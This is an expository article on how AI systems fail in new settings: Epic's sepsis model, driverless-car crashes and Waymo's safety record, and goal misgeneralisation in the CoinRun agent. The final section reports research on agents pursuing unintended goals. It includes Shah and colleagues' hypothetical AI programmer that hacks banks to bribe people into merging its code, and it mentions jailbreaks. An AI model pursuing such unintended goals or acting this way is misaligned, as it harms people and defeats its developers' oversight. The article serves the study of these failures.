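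To test the explanation, they built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each system. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. A tenfold difference raised its score on its own test data but not in Indiana. Pooling the data may still have helped. In Indiana, the network trained on the pooled data scored 0.815, while the networks trained on one system each scored 0.725 and 0.756. These figures are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images.

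In their 2020 study of underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues showed that chance can also affect a medical model's behavior in a new setting. They trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and varied only the random seed. The networks performed almost equally on ordinary test images, but their results differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Skin-condition classifiers showed a similar spread across skin types.

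In another of their experiments, closer to the sepsis case, networks predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers altered the time of day and the selection of laboratory tests in the records, both of which depend partly on how a hospital organises its work. Some predictions changed, and the random seed influenced which ones. Epic's original model was a penalised logistic regression, which normally has a single best set of weights, so a random seed is unlikely to explain its failure. But the choice among inputs that carry nearly the same information could still have mattered.

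### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can train it on their own records. It predicts sepsis under the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires both suspected infection and organ dysfunction.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adapted it to their own patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The updated model is clearly better, but nobody can attribute the gain to local training alone,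 because Epic also changed the type of model and the target, and none of the four sites tested a version without local training.

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham health system without showing the scores to clinicians, so the alerts could not influence treatment. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89. It was still 0.89 when they excluded scores after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores after the first lactate order.

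The overall figure also depends on who is in the sample. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without admission, and very few of them had sepsis. These people are fairly easy to distinguish from seriously ill inpatients. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The 2021 Michigan study covered only hospitalised patients, so comparing its AUC of 0.63 with the new 0.89 exaggerates the improvement.

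False alerts remain common. In the four-system study, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at thresholds that caught 60% of cases. The threshold for catching 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or raise far more alerts than it expected. Neither 2026 study measured whether the model improved survival. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

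### Local validation and regulation

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients, and note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham is a good way to do this, because the hospital can compare scores with outcomes before anyone acts on the scores, choose its own threshold, and check emergency and admitted patients separately. It also has to repeat these measurements, since alerts rose during the pandemic without any change to the model. Monitoring becomes harder once clinicians receive the alerts, because the alerts may prompt them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the Sepsis-3 definition uses to identify a case.

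Regulators mostly deal with the manufacturer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised a different sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which had an AUC of 0.81 in external validation according to *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*. FDA guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer submit a plan of future modifications and the tests they must pass, then make those modifications without a new application each time. Draft guidance from January 2025 adds recommendations for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale. Neither document requires each hospital to test a model on its own patients before switching on the alerts.

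## Driverless cars and the conditions they are approved for

Unlike a hospital that installs a sepsis model, a company that wants to run driverless cars in California has to state where and in what conditions they will drive, test them there, and get permission before widening those conditions. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a very good safety record under this system. But driverless cars have failed inside their approved conditions, because a list of roads, speeds and weather leaves out most of what can happen on a street.

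### How companies define the conditions

In 2016 the first US federal policy on automated vehicles recommended that an operational design domain cover speeds, types of road, geographic area and environmental conditions such as weather. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the domain of the test cars that Uber ran in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018:

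| Condition | Where the cars could drive themselves |
|---|---|
| Place | Routes that Uber had mapped in advance |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph |
| Roads | Urban and rural roads, but not highways |
| Weather | Most weather, but not heavy rain or snow |
| Surface | Dry or wet, but without accumulated snow |
| Light | Day, twilight or night |

The software would not engage outside the mapped routes, but the human operator was responsible for other conditions, such as the weather. Shortly before the car left its mapped route, the system sounded an alert so that the operator could take over. If the operator did nothing, it sounded another alert and gradually slowed the car.

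A car without an operator has to deal with such situations by itself. Its makers program it to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping somewhere out of traffic. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, ranked malfunctions by how much driving ability they left, according to an engineering analysis it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). After a minor malfunction, the car finished its shift or drove back to its depot. After a more serious one, it pulled over. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped in its lane. Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because it means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal.

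Companies usually start with a limited domain and widen it in steps. In 2018 Waymo received California's first permit to test cars without a safety driver. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit covered day and night driving in a marked area, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph. In August 2026, over six months after Waymo applied, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved a new type of vehicle and service in more of Northern and Southern California.

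California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires at least 50,000 miles of automated test driving throughout the intended domain before a company can deploy its cars. The state can also shrink that domain at short notice. Under the rules in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, driverless cars must leave an area that officials close to them during an emergency.

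### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts normally define the domain early in development. They can often give a sensible range for a single condition, but they find it much harder to say how the limits depend on one another, for example how an aircraft's landing speed depends on visibility and weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the domain from recorded operating conditions instead.

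Each record is a point xᵢ, a list of numbers such as speed and rainfall. The method places a bell-shaped function αᵢ on every point, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines the functions into a single score for any new condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) ⋯ (1 − α_N(x))

The condition belongs to the domain if its score, α(x), is at least some threshold. The developers set the threshold using records they kept out of the construction, so that it wrongly excludes only a small, agreed share of those records. They can also supply conditions they know to be outside the domain. If one of these scores too high, the method repeatedly narrows whichever function contributes most to its score until the score is low enough.

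Suppose a car has driven in dry weather and in rain of 2 mm an hour, the function at each of these values has a width of 1 mm, and the threshold for being inside the domain is 0.5. Rain of 1 mm scores 0.85 and rain of 3 mm scores 0.61, so both are inside. Rain of 4 mm scores 0.14 and is outside. If engineers know that the car cannot cope with 3 mm and want the score for 3 mm to be below 0.4, the method halves the squared width of the function at 2 mm. This lowers the score for 3 mm to 0.37, while 1 mm scores 0.75 and stays inside.

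Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation problem, so its value for cars is unproven. A more basic limitation is that a condition occurring once in the records counts as much as one occurring a thousand times, so a high score doesn't mean the system has much experience with the conditions counted. The score also depends only on the quantities someone chose to record. If these are speed, rain and road type, unusual behaviour by a pedestrian won't affect it.

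### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car met every condition in Uber's operational design domain, as the road was dry and lit and the car was on a mapped route at no more than 45 mph.

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. The software assigned pedestrians no such goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path.

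The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of the woman and her bicycle:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
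| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, so the missing goal for people away from crosswalks cannot be the whole explanation. The software assumed that an object would keep its class long enough for it to learn how the object was moving, and this assumption failed. She walked steadily across the road, but the software lost the evidence of this each time it changed her class. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away. A simple calculation from its speed and braking limits gives a stopping distance of about 140 feet.

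When the software recognised the danger, another assumption failed. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so they made the system wait for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, and it did this 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

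The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation, which makes an operator's attention a poor final safeguard. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available again, changed its own software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision.

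### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian who had entered the far crosswalk against the signal crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then started again and dragged her about 20 feet.

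The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise and found that the car had tracked the pedestrian in the crosswalk, but that its tracking became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her. The car detected something in the space ahead and began to brake 0.25 seconds before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

The decisive error came next, when the software misclassified the collision. It registered the contact correctly, but inferred the point of impact from where the car's sensors had last tracked nearby objects. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the relevant laser sensors, which detected only her raised leg, to one side. The software therefore recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but after this side impact the car was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's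 edge wrongly, so it started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The trapped pedestrian caused unusual wheel movement, which made the car stop again after it had reached 7.7 mph. If it hadn't stopped, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact and saw that the car was already pulling over.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision. The designers had assumed that the car would know where it had been hit, but it is least likely to know this when a person is close to the bumper or underneath it. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her should at least wait for remote staff to approve any further movement. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate. It concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable,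 but Koopman, using figures from the same analysis, says that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented it.

Neither investigation found an ordinary sensor or software malfunction. The equipment did what its designers had specified, as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 had done.

### How many miles are enough

Before this crash, Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. A short calculation shows how little that proved.

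Treat each mile as a separate trial with the same probability p of a failure. The probability of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a car with rate p would complete it without failure at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the tester needs about 3/p miles.

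In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12.5 years. With one death, the same level of confidence requires about 435 million miles.

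After n miles without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Cruise's five million miles gave an upper limit of 0.6 pedestrian injuries per million miles. Waymo's published comparison figures put the rate for human drivers in its cities at about 0.34, so Cruise's cars could have been considerably worse than human drivers and still have had the same record. California's 50,000 test miles give an upper limit of 60 failures per million miles. Testers can find frequent faults in that distance, but they can learn almost nothing about the rate of serious injuries.

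### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it does not settle the question of deaths, because Waymo's comparison puts fatal crashes in one category with serious injuries. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they allow a firmer conclusion from the same mileage. These are the rates of crashes per million miles:

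| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Serious injury or death: humans | Serious injury or death: Waymo | Any injury: humans | Any injury: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 6.44 | 0.81 |
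| All | 271.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 3.77 | 0.67 |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. If the cars were as dangerous as the average human driver, the probability of so few crashes would be far below one in a billion. The cars had 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. The smallest reduction was 48%, for rear-end collisions.

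The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, which matters because dense districts have more crashes. For injuries of any severity, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the figures for serious injuries in this way.

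Waymo does the analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but it uses crash reports that US regulators require and publishes its data so that others can check the results. Peer-reviewed papers describe the method. The figures show that Waymo's cars are much safer than the drivers now on those streets. That human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person.

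The advantage has also lasted as the service has grown. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes after about 170 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer after more than 220 million miles, in data that included Atlanta for the first time. This is strong evidence that a company can deploy a learned system in a varied, open environment, limit where it operates, expand in steps, and keep the rate of serious harm low.

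### From one city to another

The 3/p rule assumes that future miles resemble past ones. If a new city has a different mix of scenes, the bound used for the tomato sorter says the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of W, where W is the largest factor by which any kind of scene is more common there. Nobody can estimate W for snow because the cities in Waymo's comparison have hardly any. More driving in Phoenix would not show how the cars behave on a snow-covered road.

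The evidence is much weaker for each city separately. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but that distance only puts an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles on their serious crash rate. The human rate there is 0.22, so the Atlanta figures alone cannot show that Waymo is safer. The limit is slightly below the human rate in Austin (0.14 against 0.17) and well below it in Los Angeles (0.04 against 0.15).

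But there is good reason to think that the system transfers well between these cities. The injury crash rate for human drivers varies more than threefold, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's varies only from 0.52 to 0.86. Waymo's rate in Atlanta, where it has driven the fewest miles, is within its range for the other cities. Results from the other cities should therefore count when judging a sixth one with similar roads and weather.

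Software updates also weaken the evidence. Waymo added about 50 million miles to its record from April through June 2026. At that rate, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months. The company updates its software far more often, so a record that long combines results from many versions. It is good evidence about the next version only if the process for producing and checking each version remains reliable.

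### Simulating rare scenes

A scene that occurs once in ten million miles would have come up only about 27 times in Waymo's entire record. Engineers can simulate it 3,000 times in different forms. If the car never fails in these simulations, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of such scenes, provided the simulated scenes are like the real ones.

To turn such results into a failure rate per mile, an engineer would have to add up every kind of scene s:

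failure rate = Σ f(s) × p(s)

A driverless car's expected number of failures per mile is the sum of f(s)p(s) over all scenes s, where f(s) is how often the scene occurs per mile and p(s) is the probability that the car fails in it. Simulation can estimate p(s), but f(s) has to be measured on real roads, and the sum omits scenes that nobody thought to simulate.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to search for edge-case scenes. One model reads the system's safety requirements and a description of the system and its surroundings, then proposes a layout of obstacles. Another model criticises the proposal, for example for being unrealistic, so that the program can refine it. The program then runs the scene in a simulator, measures how the vehicle behaves, and either varies the scene if it is revealing or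 tries something new. They report that this method finds more hazards than simpler ways of generating scenes.

They relate their work to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles that covers hazards arising without any malfunction, as in Tempe and San Francisco. The standard distinguishes unsafe scenes that engineers already know about from those they don't. A generator can find unsafe scenes that engineers didn't know about, but it cannot show that none remain.

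Simulation can also miss a fault in a scene that engineers did think of. Suppose Uber had simulated a woman crossing with a bicycle, but had given the prediction software the correct label, "pedestrian". The software might well have predicted her path, because its trouble in Tempe began when the labels assigned from real sensor data kept changing. The engineers of Ariane 5 made this kind of mistake when they simulated complete flights with software in place of the real guidance unit. Hodge and colleagues note that even crude simulators can expose faults in a robot's navigation, so a failure in simulation is worth investigating. A pass is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces what the sensors would receive.

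### School buses, dark traffic lights and closed lanes

Waymo's failures in 2025 and 2026 mostly involved scenes that human drivers recognise easily. Late in 2025 the company issued a recall, a software update to stop its cars from passing school buses that had stopped with flashing red lights. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, began to investigate whether the update had failed. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Crash statistics are a poor guide to this kind of fault, because a car can pass many school buses illegally before it hits a child. Investigators are also examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

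In December 2025 a power cut left traffic lights dark across a large part of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and held up traffic. Waymo said its software treats a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks remote staff to confirm, and so many requests arrived at once that replies were slow. A single broken light would not have revealed this weakness. The rule of 3/p treats each mile as a separate trial, but here many cars met the same problem within hours and depended on the same staff.

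In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the intersection cleared, the car drove on without a signal from the officer and collided with another vehicle, as the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reports in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo found that its software had not reliably retained the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. The Uber and Cruise cars had also failed to use something they had detected moments earlier. Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November.

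On freeways, the cars had trouble recognising where they were allowed to drive. Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, eight Waymo cars entered lanes that traffic cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles had closed. On 6 November, Waymo restricted the conditions in which the cars could operate to keep them away from such lanes, but three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass a police patrol that was weaving across the freeway to slow the traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes that he had never heard of this manoeuvre when he first encountered it, but stayed behind the patrol car out of common sense.

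California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways in mid-November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury. But Waymo's favourable crash figures are not evidence that its cars are safe on freeways, because its benchmark excludes freeway driving.

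The company and the regulator could withdraw the cars from every freeway within days because a map shows where the freeways are. A restriction covering only closed lanes was harder to enforce because a lane can close at any time. Either the company must learn of the closure in time or the car must recognise the cones, which the cars had failed to do. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the recall.

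## A game-playing agent that kept its skill and pursued the wrong goal

The driverless cars failed because their software misjudged a scene or lost track of something in it. An agent can also move skilfully through an unfamiliar scene but head for the wrong place. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle new levels. The experiment dates from 2021 and its agent only played this game, but researchers still build on the result.

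### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles and moving enemies stand in between, and touching one ends the attempt. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this game by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent, a neural network that received only the pixels on the screen, practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels until it reached the coin reliably.

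The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place in each level. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

During training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every level. The layouts varied a lot, so the agent learned to jump well, but none of the 100,000 levels rewarded it for preferring the coin to the end.

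Even "reach the end" only roughly describes the goal the agent learned. One part of its network chose actions, and another, the critic, estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, away from where the estimates were highest. "The agent's goal" is therefore shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour, and two parts of one network can learn different patterns.

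### How often it missed the coin

Langosco and colleagues gave the miss rate only in a chart, so the clearest figures come from a replication. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them and missed it in the other 41%, which includes levels where it died or got stuck.

The trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but this is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin, which often lies on its route. A program that always moved right and jumped at random got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's lead of 3.6 percentage points could come entirely from its skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, a policy that treats the coin as invisible, and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin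 may have slightly influenced its behavior.

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, read its chart as showing that 2% cut the failures to about a third. Later work sometimes describes the 2% as preventing the failure, which looks too strong. The same commenter noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when the coin was randomly placed in more of their training levels.

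### Wrong goals, lost skill and bad rewards

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system keeps its skill under distribution shift but competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. It's easy to confuse with two other failures:

| | Reward in training | Skill in the new setting | Score on that reward | Example in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
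| Loss of skill | Correct | Lost | Low | Someone changes the image contrast and the agent flounders |
| Badly specified reward | Wrong | Kept | High | Designers reward movement to the right, and the agent runs past coins |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Correct | Kept | Low | The coin moves and the agent runs past it |

The contrast example comes from conference slides by Langosco and colleagues, while the one about rewarding movement is invented. One system can have more than one of these faults. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may also generalise badly from it.

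To separate a wrong goal from lost skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules d for reacting to what is in front of the agent

η is the weight each goal or rule has before anyone sees the trajectory. If the first sum is larger and the reward is low, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, they constructed paths to the place where the goal used to be, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that something goal-directed had produced them. For mostly random paths, the probability was about 7%. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

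In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use a looser test that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They ask whether the system could do the intended task in the new setting after a little tuning, and whether its behaviour there fits some other task. The test doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

### Why competence can do more harm than breakdown

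Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at first. During training, an expert bot often visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. They then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and repeatedly lost points, although its inputs included the reward it had just received. When they instead turned the image the agent saw upside down, it got stuck. An agent that is stuck or acting at random usually ends this game with 0 or 1 points, but the agent that skilfully followed the anti-expert ended well below zero.

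A confused classifier is more like the stuck agent because its mistakes, like the tomato sorter's, don't build on one another. An agent with the wrong goal takes many actions toward that goal and works around obstacles. Its behaviour looks normal from moment to moment, so an operator watching for erratic movement would see nothing wrong.

Better planning can make this worse. Some agents plan with two learned parts, one that predicts an action's result and another that rates that result. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if the ratings are systematically biased, improving the predictions may only make the agent more efficient at reaching the wrong result. Work that normally improves generalisation could therefore be useless or harmful here.

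Shah and colleagues extend the argument to catastrophic outcomes. In one of their stories, an AI programmer that learned to get people to click "merge" on its code ends up hacking banks to bribe those people. Shah and colleagues call the story's details quite implausible, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such an outcome.

### Work on prediction and prevention since 2025

A few random coins may not be enough in other tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour, and scale the reward so that each level yields between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is at most α below the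 best possible. Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the optimum and α ≤ ε, it can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. This can happen, for example, when 1% of the levels separate the goals and training stops within 0.02 of the optimum.

Their remedy is to train on regret, the gap between the best reward any policy π′ could get in a level θ and the reward that the agent's policy π gets there:

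G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

A second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels where regret is high. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin has moved, so the adversary supplies more of those levels, even if they were rare at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best result against a perfect adversary is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels. The proof requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels, and developers must be able to generate those levels.

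They tested this on three maze games. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals; in the third, it did so until about 1% did. In a game where cheese usually lay in one corner, every adversarial method worked when 1% of the levels separated the goals. The best version still worked in all three games when only 0.001% did, but it used an algorithm that calculated the best possible reward exactly, which real tasks rarely allow. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, one method that estimated the best possible reward from experience did worse than ordinary training.

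Armstrong and colleagues had tried another approach on CoinRun. Their program used unlabelled images from the new levels to generate two hypotheses about the reward, and a person picked one. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, a clear gain over 59%. However, the method is proprietary and needs access to the new setting before deployment.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict which goal an agent will pursue. They first analysed 108 agents trained to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes, 96 of them on two goals in succession. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects. If every object has a score s, the model for an agent's choice is:

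P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted which object the agents would favour in about 90% of the other pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences where their training had left the choice open. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also lasted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, and reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young then built a simple model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training history, though so far it covers only coloured shapes in small mazes.

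### The dispute over skill and alignment

People often cite CoinRun in a wider argument about whether an AI's capabilities or its alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, will generalise further beyond its training. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalise better. He expects that some AI will eventually become competent far outside its training, and that its alignment will not extend as far.

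Yudkowsky defends the same conclusion. His first premise is that the world corrects false beliefs. A system that is wrong about how bridges carry loads will build bridges that collapse, whatever purpose it has for them. Accurate beliefs and good planning are useful for almost any goal, so training on many tasks keeps reinforcing them. His second premise is that nothing comparable corrects goals. A system with accurate beliefs and an unintended goal can do well everywhere its developers check, and its later successes won't move its goal closer to the one they intended. In CoinRun, bad jumps reduced the agent's reward in level after level, but a preference for the end of the level never did.

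*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds the premise that training neural networks favours simple rules. This bias helps "acting smart" to generalise more than it helps "acting aligned with human values". On this view, the main obstacle is not that the AI will misunderstand what its supervisors want. Supporters also cite human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about that.

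Quintin Pope, a critic of this position, rejects the comparison with evolution. Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and built-in rewards but never trained anyone's particular behaviour, and humanity's sudden gain in ability came largely from culture, which accumulates knowledge much faster than genes do. AI developers train behaviour directly, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same break. He assumes that training a model to act a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. He adds that past advances in capability have not broken alignment methods. His opponents answer that those advances were small compared with the ones they worry about.

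Beren Millidge goes further and expects alignment to generalise better than capability. He argues that values are simpler to learn than skills, because judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Human writing is also full of judgements about what is good or bad, so a language model learns about values early and from broad data. Developers can add synthetic examples at that stage, before the model can deceive them.

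The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. Beren's premises make it likely that a model will recognise what people value in a new situation, but Soares's side can accept this and still deny that the model will act on it. They can point to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to drop its restrictions while leaving it just as capable. But jailbreaks are deliberate attacks, and a model that fails under attack may still behave well in unfamiliar but ordinary situations. Brown and Young's result gives some support to Beren's point about early learning, though it would apply equally to a bad value learned early.

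Yudkowsky seems right about missing feedback, and the argument with α and ε is a precise version of his point. However, that argument shows only that a wrong goal can survive training. The goal that training produces depends on the network's biases and on what it learned earlier. Pope and Beren's case is strongest on this point.

### What CoinRun can show about large models

The CoinRun experiment shows that an agent can learn an unintended goal despite a correct reward, excellent training results and 100,000 varied levels. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately fixed the coin's position. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in many of their own examples.

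The result also does not show that, in general, skill generalises further than goals. The test moved the coin, which mattered for the goal, but left the enemies and the rules of movement unchanged, so the agent's skill faced a much milder shift than its goal did. When the image contrast changed instead, the skill failed.

The agent's only information about coins also came from the game. A large language model is trained on text about coins and why people want them before anyone trains it to pursue a goal. This could make the intended goal much easier to learn, as Beren would expect, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. Shah and colleagues gave a 280-billion-parameter model ten worked arithmetic examples, each including questions to the user about two unknown quantities. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still produced the question "What's 6?"

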